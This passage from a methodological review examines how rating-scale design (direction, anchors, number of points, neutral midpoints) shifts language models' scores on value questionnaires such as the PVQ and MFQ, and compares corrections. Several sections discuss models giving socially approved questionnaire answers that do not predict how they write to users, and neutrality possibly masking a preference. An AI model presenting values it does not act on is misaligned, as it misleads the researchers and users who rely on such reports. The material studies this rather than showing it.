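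The likely reason is that toxicity ranges from none to a lot, while political leaning and sentiment range between two opposites. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models seem to have used 0 for "not toxic", although the prompt told them to give harmless texts the lowest score. A harmless comment rated 0 then gets a normalised score of 0.5 instead of 0. Jo and colleagues caution that toxicity was the only task of this kind, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

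The same confusion could arise if a researcher put signed numbers on the PVQ or the MFQ-2. A model might choose a number near 0 for a description that does not fit it at all. This would raise the lowest scores most, so the average score would rise and the differences between scores would shrink.

### How much of the range effect is rounding

Changing the range moved scores by 0.128 when models had to use whole numbers but by 0.068 when they could give any number. Rounding is an obvious explanation for the difference.

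The table uses the earlier rounding rule to estimate how large this effect could be, again assuming evenly spread positions and a model that picks the nearest answer.

| Numbers of points compared | Average difference from rounding alone |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 11 | 0.120 |
| 3 and 21 | 0.125 |
| 5 and 11 | 0.065 |
| 5 and 21 | 0.060 |
| 11 and 21 | 0.025 |

The average is 0.087, about two thirds of the 0.128 that Jo and colleagues measured. Rounding could therefore explain the whole gap of 0.060 between the two formats, but not all of the change in scores, because scores still changed by 0.068 when the models did not have to round. Some of that 0.068 may also come from rounding, since the models often chose whole numbers even when they could have given decimals.

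The two effects do not add up directly, because on some texts they work in opposite directions. If they are independent, their combined size is roughly √(0.087² + 0.068²) = 0.11, slightly below the measured 0.128. The wording of the answers could account for the difference. The lowest answer for sentiment was "negative" on the three-point scale and "very negative" on the five-point scale. A mildly critical review would get the lowest score on the first scale but probably not on the second, whichever rounding rule the model followed.

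The true positions were probably not spread evenly either, so the estimate of 0.087 is only a guide. A text exactly at the middle or at either end of the range gets the same score at all four scale lengths, but the scores for a text near 0.25 can differ by about 0.13 on average over the six comparisons.

Half of the comparisons involve a three-point scale, where rounding is coarsest. Without them, the estimated effect of rounding falls from 0.087 to 0.050. Most of the scale changes in the study are much larger than a change from five to six points, so the study's average range effect is a poor guide to choosing between those two.

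Two other studies changed the format of numeric answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), models that simulated survey respondents either chose among 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, or gave any number from 0 to 100. The answers clustered at a few values with fixed steps and were distributed more smoothly with free choice, but the average was too low in both formats.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested a more drastic change by having three OpenAI models judge whether one business model was better than another. Each model answered 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "No" in the yes/no format but leaned towards "Yes" in the other two, while o4-mini was fairly consistent. The test used only one statement, so it adds only a little to the earlier evidence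 against yes/no versions of a value questionnaire.

### Format effects compared with differences between countries

The size of a format effect is easier to interpret when compared with a real difference between groups of people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) made this comparison using 180 opinion questions with four-point scales that people in 15 countries had answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114.

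Five models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one test, the researchers reversed the order of the answers but kept the numbers running from 1 to 4, so 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In the other, they kept the scale the same but told the model to reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. The second test is useful for studying anchors because the model reads the same numbers and phrases in both versions, and only the form of its reply changes.

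Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models, and the effects often exceeded 0.114. Khan and colleagues conclude that trivial changes of format can matter more than real cultural differences. Their formula multiplies each format's average by its share of the answers before subtracting, so with equal numbers of answers in both formats, the effect is half the difference between the averages. An effect of 0.114 would then mean the averages differed by about 0.23, or 0.7 points on a four-point scale. The comparison with a standard deviation is still fair, because the standard deviation of two values is also half the difference between them.

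In another experiment, the models rated 100 pairs of cover letters for each of six cultural dimensions. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters in each pair to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers varied the number of scale points and three other aspects of the task.

| What varied | Effects on the six dimensions | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 scale points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 0.057 |
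| Comparing two letters or rating each one | 0.025 to 0.168 | 0.078 |
| Role given to the model: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 0.209 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 0.339 |

The number of points had the smallest average effect, even though the three scales also differed in other ways. Only the five-point scale had a neutral answer. "Very likely" was the highest answer on the four-point and five-point scales, but the six-point scale had "Extremely likely" above it. These differences could have enlarged the effect or partly cancelled out. If each score is the difference between two letters' ratings, as in the researchers' comparison of the two ways of rating, a shift that raised both ratings equally would also not appear in the scores.

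A neutral midpoint had a far larger effect in the study's last experiment. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people from one country and people from another, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate such choices for every pair of 11 countries, on a four-point scale without a neutral answer and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

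GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose the neutral answer, "No preference", every time. All 11 countries therefore scored exactly 0.50, leaving no differences or ranking among them.

The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives came largely from the forced choice. But its consistent neutrality could also be a trained response that hides a weak preference, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell. As with the earlier comparisons between values, the effect would probably be smaller on the PVQ.

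### Why "most" depends on the measure

Unlike the World Values Survey study, Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the scale's length mattered more than its direction. Two of their three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were also in the World Values Survey study, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers to only 8% of the questions after the scale was reversed. When Merzlyakova and colleagues compared the same model's answers with the US public's, reversing the scale made a large difference only on the two-point scale.

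Rupprecht and colleagues counted any change in the distribution of answers, while Merzlyakova and colleagues compared combined ratings, in which changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on four values. The table shows the results of three invented changes to the scale.

| Effect of the change | Scores that stay the same | Average absolute change | Change in level | Change in spread | Order |
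|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.08 | None | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | Unchanged |
| The two middle scores swap places | Half | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | Changes |
| Every score moves a fifth of the way to 0.5 | None | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.14 | Unchanged |

Any of these changes could count as the largest, depending on what is measured. Raising every score has the largest effect on the level, but centring removes that effect completely. Swapping two scores causes the largest average change and is the only change that alters the order, but it leaves half of the scores unchanged. Moving the scores towards 0.5 has the smallest average effect but is the only change that affects the spread.

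Which feature of the scale moves scores most also depends on how much the researcher changes each one. A feature can seem important because an experiment tested extreme versions of it, such as a scale with only two points.

### The four features compared

For the versions of the PVQ and the MFQ that researchers use, scale direction has the best evidence of a large effect on the level of scores. Andersen and Dichas found shifts of more than half a point per item on the MFQ-30, and the results of Song and colleagues imply shifts of a full point for some PVQ values. A neutral midpoint could have the largest effect on the spread of scores, but this is less certain because the evidence comes from other tasks. The effect of anchors is harder to rank because most experiments changed them together with something else. The choice between five and six points probably matters least, if the wording stays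 similar and the change does not add a neutral answer.

| Feature | Level | Spread | Order | Best evidence | Closeness to the PVQ and the MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale direction | Can shift by half a point or more per item | Can grow or shrink | Can change when some values shift and others do not | Andersen and Dichas; Song and colleagues | Very close: the questionnaires themselves, but only open models |
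| Anchors | Can rise or fall; signed numbers raised toxicity scores | Can grow or shrink, depending on how the model interprets the numbers | Unknown | Schwager and colleagues; Jo and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Moderate to low: personality tests, opinion questions and ratings of texts |
| Number of points | Large changes with two points; probably small ones between four and six | Rounding can change it slightly | Rounding can reverse values with similar scores | Merzlyakova and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Jo and colleagues | Moderate to low: opinion statements, cover letters and other texts |
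| Neutral midpoint | Moves towards the middle if the model often chooses the neutral answer | Usually shrinks, and can fall to zero | Can produce ties | Rupprecht and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Moderate to low: survey questions and forced comparisons |

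## Corrections and what a corrected score shows

Nobody knows which version of a rating scale comes closest to a model's true scores, so researchers cannot avoid scale effects by picking the right one. They can instead average over several versions, add reverse-keyed items, have the model sort the items rather than rate them, or publish the scores from every version. Each method removes or exposes some scale effects and misses others.

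### Averaging over scale versions

Averaging scores from a scale and its reversal can cancel a bias towards certain numbers or positions in the list, but not a general tendency to accept or reject descriptions. Averaging over different anchors or numbers of points is harder to justify, because the errors from digits and letters, or from six-point and seven-point scales, are not guaranteed to be in opposite directions.

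This correction requires at least twice as many prompts, unless the researcher repeats each prompt less often, but it is usually worthwhile. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 compared chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 62.5% of the time when it saw the answers in different orders, and 60.9% when the same money was spent on repeating a single order.

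GYROval is a benchmark of cultural values that avoids rating scales. Twenty models choose between two defensible courses of action in each of 224 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side of a value axis, such as emancipation rather than obedience. This format has no anchors or midpoint, but the two options still have an order, which Didenko and colleagues never reversed in the main experiment. Instead, they asked each model every question 30 or 50 times, at a setting where answers hardly vary. The typical model gave the same answer to a question in 99.5% of runs, so its thousands of answers held about as much information as 227 independent ones.

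The fixed order matters because the option that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score higher. Models often favor one position. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of responses in both orders, and the order affected the choices of all 18 model configurations with enough usable data. These configurations chose the first response between 39% and 66% of the time.

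If the GYROval models differed as much, two models with identical preferences could score about 0.22 apart on the benchmark's 0–1 scale. By comparison, all twenty models score within 0.29 of each other. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the pilot's records don't include the number of items or the size of the effect.

### Adding reverse-keyed items

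Reverse-keyed items reveal a model's general tendency to accept or reject items, which averaging does not remove. Suppose a researcher writes reversed items for two PVQ values, and a model gives these average ratings on the 1–6 scale. The last two columns show the results of the response-bias equation.

| Value | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Trait *θ* | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
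| Benevolence | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Power | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

With the forward-keyed items alone, the two values are 2.5 points apart, but the corrected gap is 2.0. Centring would have left the gap at 2.5, because it can't remove a bias that differs between values. Reversed items are therefore most useful when the bias differs in this way, or when a study compares the overall score levels of several models.

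These corrections do not remove social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others approve of. A model that gives answers that make it look kind will rate kind descriptions high and unkind ones low, just as a model that valued kindness would.

Reverse-worded items, for which agreement lowers the score, should appear as often as ordinary items for every value, because Meyer and colleagues found that a researcher can manufacture a personality profile through the choice of items. For example, a model that favours high numbers looks more anxious on "I worry about things" than on "I keep my cool". The main drawback is that a researcher would have to write reverse-worded items for the PVQ or the MFQ and test them on people, because the existing human data would not cover them.

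Reversed items also make scoring errors more likely. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of models as survey respondents. In that audit, 13 reverse-keyed items were already recoded in the human file but not in the model file. A respondent with a consistently positive attitude therefore scored high on these items in one file and low in the other, which roughly doubled the apparent difference between people and models. With the revised scoring, GPT-5.4 mini fell from first of 37 models to tenth of 36.

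The audit had also measured acquiescence by subtracting the reverse-keyed average from the forward-keyed average, but this difference reflects the trait rather than the bias. The corrected index uses the mean of the two averages.

### Sorting items instead of rating them

A model that must put items in order cannot rate them all high. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a Q-sort, in which respondents arrange statements in columns of fixed size. The study had five steps:

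1. The researchers compiled 140 moral statements, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status", and assigned each to one of Schwartz's nineteen values.
2. Thirty-five people sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. The columns had to hold exactly 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.
3. Twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same task but returned a single list of all 140 statements, from highest to lowest priority.
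4. A program checked that each statement appeared exactly once. It then gave the first 8 statements a score of +4, the next 12 a score of +3, and so on.
5. Each model repeated the task ten times at each of two temperatures (settings for how random its output is), which produced 240 sorts.

The column sizes are fixed, so every sort has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.14, and only the order of the items can differ. A preference for high ratings therefore has no effect, and neither does a preference for a digit, a phrase or a neutral answer, because the models never choose from a response scale.

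The method loses information about how strong a model's priorities are, because a model with strong priorities and one that is nearly indifferent get the same spread of scores. The column labels can also mislead. The shared instructions define −4 as "Extremely unacceptable", but eight statements have to go there even if the respondent agrees with all 140. In the typical sort of the largest group of people, one of these eight was the statement that it is unjust to pay two people very differently for the same work. The group ranked this statement low, but its placement doesn't show that they rejected it.

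The mix of statements also affects the scores. Forty-two of the 140 statements are about universalism-concern, but only 36 places score +2 or higher, so even a respondent who ranked this value above all others would have to place at least six of its statements lower. Humility, stimulation and power-resources have no statements, so this Q-sort cannot produce a complete PVQ-RR profile.

Sorting the statements does not remove every bias. A model may still favour statements near the start of the prompt or be influenced by the wording of the instructions. At temperature 0, two Qwen3 models gave the same order in all ten runs, while GPT-5.1's runs had an average rank correlation of only 0.48. Giving the same order every time is weak evidence that a model ranks the statements by their content, because a model that copied them back in their original order would do the same. Shuffling the statements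 between runs would reveal such copying.

Zheng and colleagues also paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1 and ran each wording three times. The average rankings under different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Randomness between runs cannot easily explain correlations this low, because if single runs correlate at 0.48, averages of three runs with the same prompt should correlate at about 0.74. Removing the response scale therefore did not make GPT-5.1's priorities independent of the prompt.

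Sorting also doesn't stop a model from putting the most socially acceptable statements first. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this tendency on a personality test. Nine models answered as 50 invented people, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On a seven-point rating scale, answers consistently shifted by a large amount towards desirable traits when the models were told to impress.

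The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. Each pair combined statements about different traits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated almost equally desirable. The tested models judged which statement was more accurate and by how much. With this format, the shift was much smaller, and the scores still largely matched the invented people's intended personalities.

Matched pairs would be harder to use with the PVQ. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so pairing only equally desirable items could remove part of what the questionnaire measures. Counting how often each value is chosen has the same limitation as a ranking, since one value's count can rise only if another's falls. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model fitted to the answers of all 50 invented people, but a study of a language model's own values has only one respondent.

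### Reporting the scores from every version

Publishing the range of scores across versions lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the scale, though it doesn't remove any bias. It needs as many prompts as averaging does. Adding versions can widen the range but never narrow it, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how many versions there were. The range also doesn't show any bias that all the versions share.

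A measure of agreement between rankings is more useful than a range for describing the order of a profile. Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 1/*m* for *m* random rankings. They ranked the twenty models in each of four roles, such as advising a user or judging somebody else's behaviour. *W* was 0.74 on the emancipation axis and 0.51 on an axis from sacred to secular values, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

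The researchers conclude that the ranking is stable although the scores are not. Averaged over the models and both axes, the score was 0.57 when a model acted for the user and 0.80 when it judged somebody else. However, agreement above chance is only weak evidence of a stable ranking. The two values of *W* correspond to average rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.35, and one model, T-lite, moved from 19th place to 4th between roles. GYROval ranks models, whereas a value profile ranks one model's values, but *W* also works for a profile if the scale versions replace the roles and the values replace the models.

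Chetvergov and colleagues go further and keep the results from different tasks separate. Their 35 model configurations rated responses to 5,144 situations, chose between those responses, and wrote answers of their own. The ratings used the six PVQ phrases without numbers. They reversed the order of the choices but not of the phrases, so a preference for the first or last phrase could still affect the ratings.

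The study reports a result as supported only if at least 80% of the replies in each of its four collections of situations are usable, and it treats unusable replies as missing rather than neutral. Ratings predicted later choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with enough data for an estimate. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half.

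Software can make it easier to run many versions of a scale. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Borin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that reads a whole experiment from one configuration file, including the models, prompt template, personas and questionnaire with its answer options. The program repeats each question for every model, persona and random seed, then converts the replies into ratings. A researcher could enter each version of a scale as a separate questionnaire and publish the file with the results.

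The program's defaults need checking before anyone uses them for the PVQ. Schelb and colleagues chose the prompt format that left the fewest unusable replies (1.2%, compared with 2.0% for plain instructions), but that format could still shift the ratings. The default rule counts how often each answer's number and phrase appear in a reply, and treats a tie as inconclusive. The reply "Not like me at all" also contains "Not like me", so on a scale without numbers the two answers could tie, and the lowest rating would be discarded.

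### What agreement across scales would prove

Differences between versions of the scale cannot cause a profile that stays the same on all of them. But a model that had learned to give socially approved answers to questionnaires would also produce the same profile each time, and it might still write quite differently to its users. Song and colleagues tested this with the eight open models whose PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 scores they had averaged over both scale directions.

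They compared these scores with a dataset called Value Portrait, which contains 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The dataset links a reply to a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to identify more with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30).

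For each model, Song and colleagues calculated the log probability of writing each reply word for word. To score a value, they averaged the log probabilities of the replies linked to it, first within each query and then across queries. A value scores high if the model assigns high probability to replies that people with that value identify with. The table shows the rank correlations between the three resulting orders of the ten values.

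| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and replies | PVQ-21 and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

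The two questionnaires agree much better with each other than with the replies. They share a format and describe people in similar ways, so their agreement of 0.74 mainly shows that models answer similar questions similarly. The gap varies between models, and is small for Qwen2.5-72B and almost absent for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-30B has the lowest agreement with PVQ-40, but it gave the top rating to every item for five of the ten values, so its questionnaire ranking contained little information.

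Song and colleagues argue that the gap arises because models can tell what questionnaire items measure. Seven of the models judged which values each item or reply concerned, and their accuracy, on an index from 0 to 1, averaged 0.69 for the PVQ-40 items but only 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies. A model that recognises a value can answer all the items about it consistently and in the approved direction. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the reply probabilities, it explained no more than expected by chance.

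To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the items to make the values less obvious. On the PVQ-40, the variation explained fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed the drop, and it was not statistically significant. On a personality test, it fell from 49% to 24%, and all eight models showed the drop. The PVQ-40 test was weak because the rewriting barely hid the values. The models' recognition index fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Recognizing the value behind an item is also not evidence of a false answer, since people can tell that an item about never annoying anyone concerns conformity too.

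The strongest objection to the comparison is that reply probabilities are only one measure of behaviour. They show how likely a model is to write each of five fixed replies, not what it would write on its own. The researchers place the method between a questionnaire and free writing. Adding up the log probabilities of the tokens also penalises long replies. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a reply of 20 tokens scores −13.9 and one of 40 tokens scores −27.7. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis per token and still found a significant gap.

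Noise could also lower the correlations. If a model's probabilities for replies linked to the same value are barely consistent, their average may be an unreliable score, which cannot correlate strongly with anything. The low correlations therefore do not prove that the PVQ profile is wrong. However, PVQ-21 profiles did help predict which replies people identified with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement.

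Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar gap with a different measure. They used other models to identify the values in free-text answers, and the median rank correlation with the PVQ-40 across 14 configurations was 0.04. That figure depends on the method of identifying values, which found no values in almost half of the answers. The two studies are good evidence that a questionnaire profile does not predict what a model writes, but neither establishes what the model's values are.

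### A reporting plan for one PVQ study

Suppose a researcher wants to report one model's profile on the PVQ-40. Eight versions of the scale would cover direction, numbering and the neutral midpoint:

| Versions | Answers | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The six standard phrases, numbered 1 to 6 | The order of the list and the numbering, in all four combinations |
| 5–6 | The same phrases without numbers | The order of the list |
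| 7–8 | The same phrases plus "Neither like me nor unlike me", without numbers | The order of the list |

Each item goes into a new conversation. The researcher uses two wordings of the instructions and runs each five times at the model's usual temperature, so every item gets ten answers per version. The researcher also uses ten extra reverse-keyed items, one for each value, to estimate response bias, and leaves them out of the value scores. The total is 50 items × 8 versions × 10 answers = 4,000 short prompts.

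Ten answers per item should be enough. If a model's answers to an item have a standard deviation of half a point, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.16, and the score for a value with four items has a standard error of 0.08. Across the six versions without a neutral answer, the highest and lowest scores for a value would differ by about 0.2 points by chance alone. If a trial run shows that the model gives the same answer every time, the researcher should replace the repeats with more wordings.

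For each version, the report gives the share of usable replies, the level, the spread, and both raw and centred scores. For all eight versions, it gives Kendall's *W* and the rank correlation for each of the 28 pairs. Adding a neutral answer changes the positions of the other answers, so versions 7 and 8 are used only to compare rankings. The report also gives how often the model chose the neutral answer, which is the main result if the model chose it most of the time.

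The researcher should fix the criteria for a stable profile before the first run. No standard exists, but these would be reasonable:

- At least 80% of the replies are usable in every version.
- The rank correlations average at least 0.9, which corresponds to a *W* of 0.91, and none is below 0.8.
- No centred score varies by more than 0.5 points across versions 1–6.
- The highest and lowest values are at least one point apart in each of versions 1–6, which rules out a flat profile.

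Here are invented results for four of the ten values:

| Value | Average centred score, versions 1–6 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Security | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Power | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.7 |

The profile as a whole fails because the score for security varies by 0.7 points. The researcher can still report that benevolence scored at least 2.8 points above power in all six versions. The ranges for benevolence and universalism overlap, but both scores may have risen and fallen together, so the researcher has to compare them within each version to see whether their order changed.

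A profile that meets all four criteria describes how the model answers the PVQ-40. A claim about how the model treats users requires separate evidence, such as its choices between pairs of replies, with each pair shown in both orders. The report should present those results next to the profile without averaging the two.
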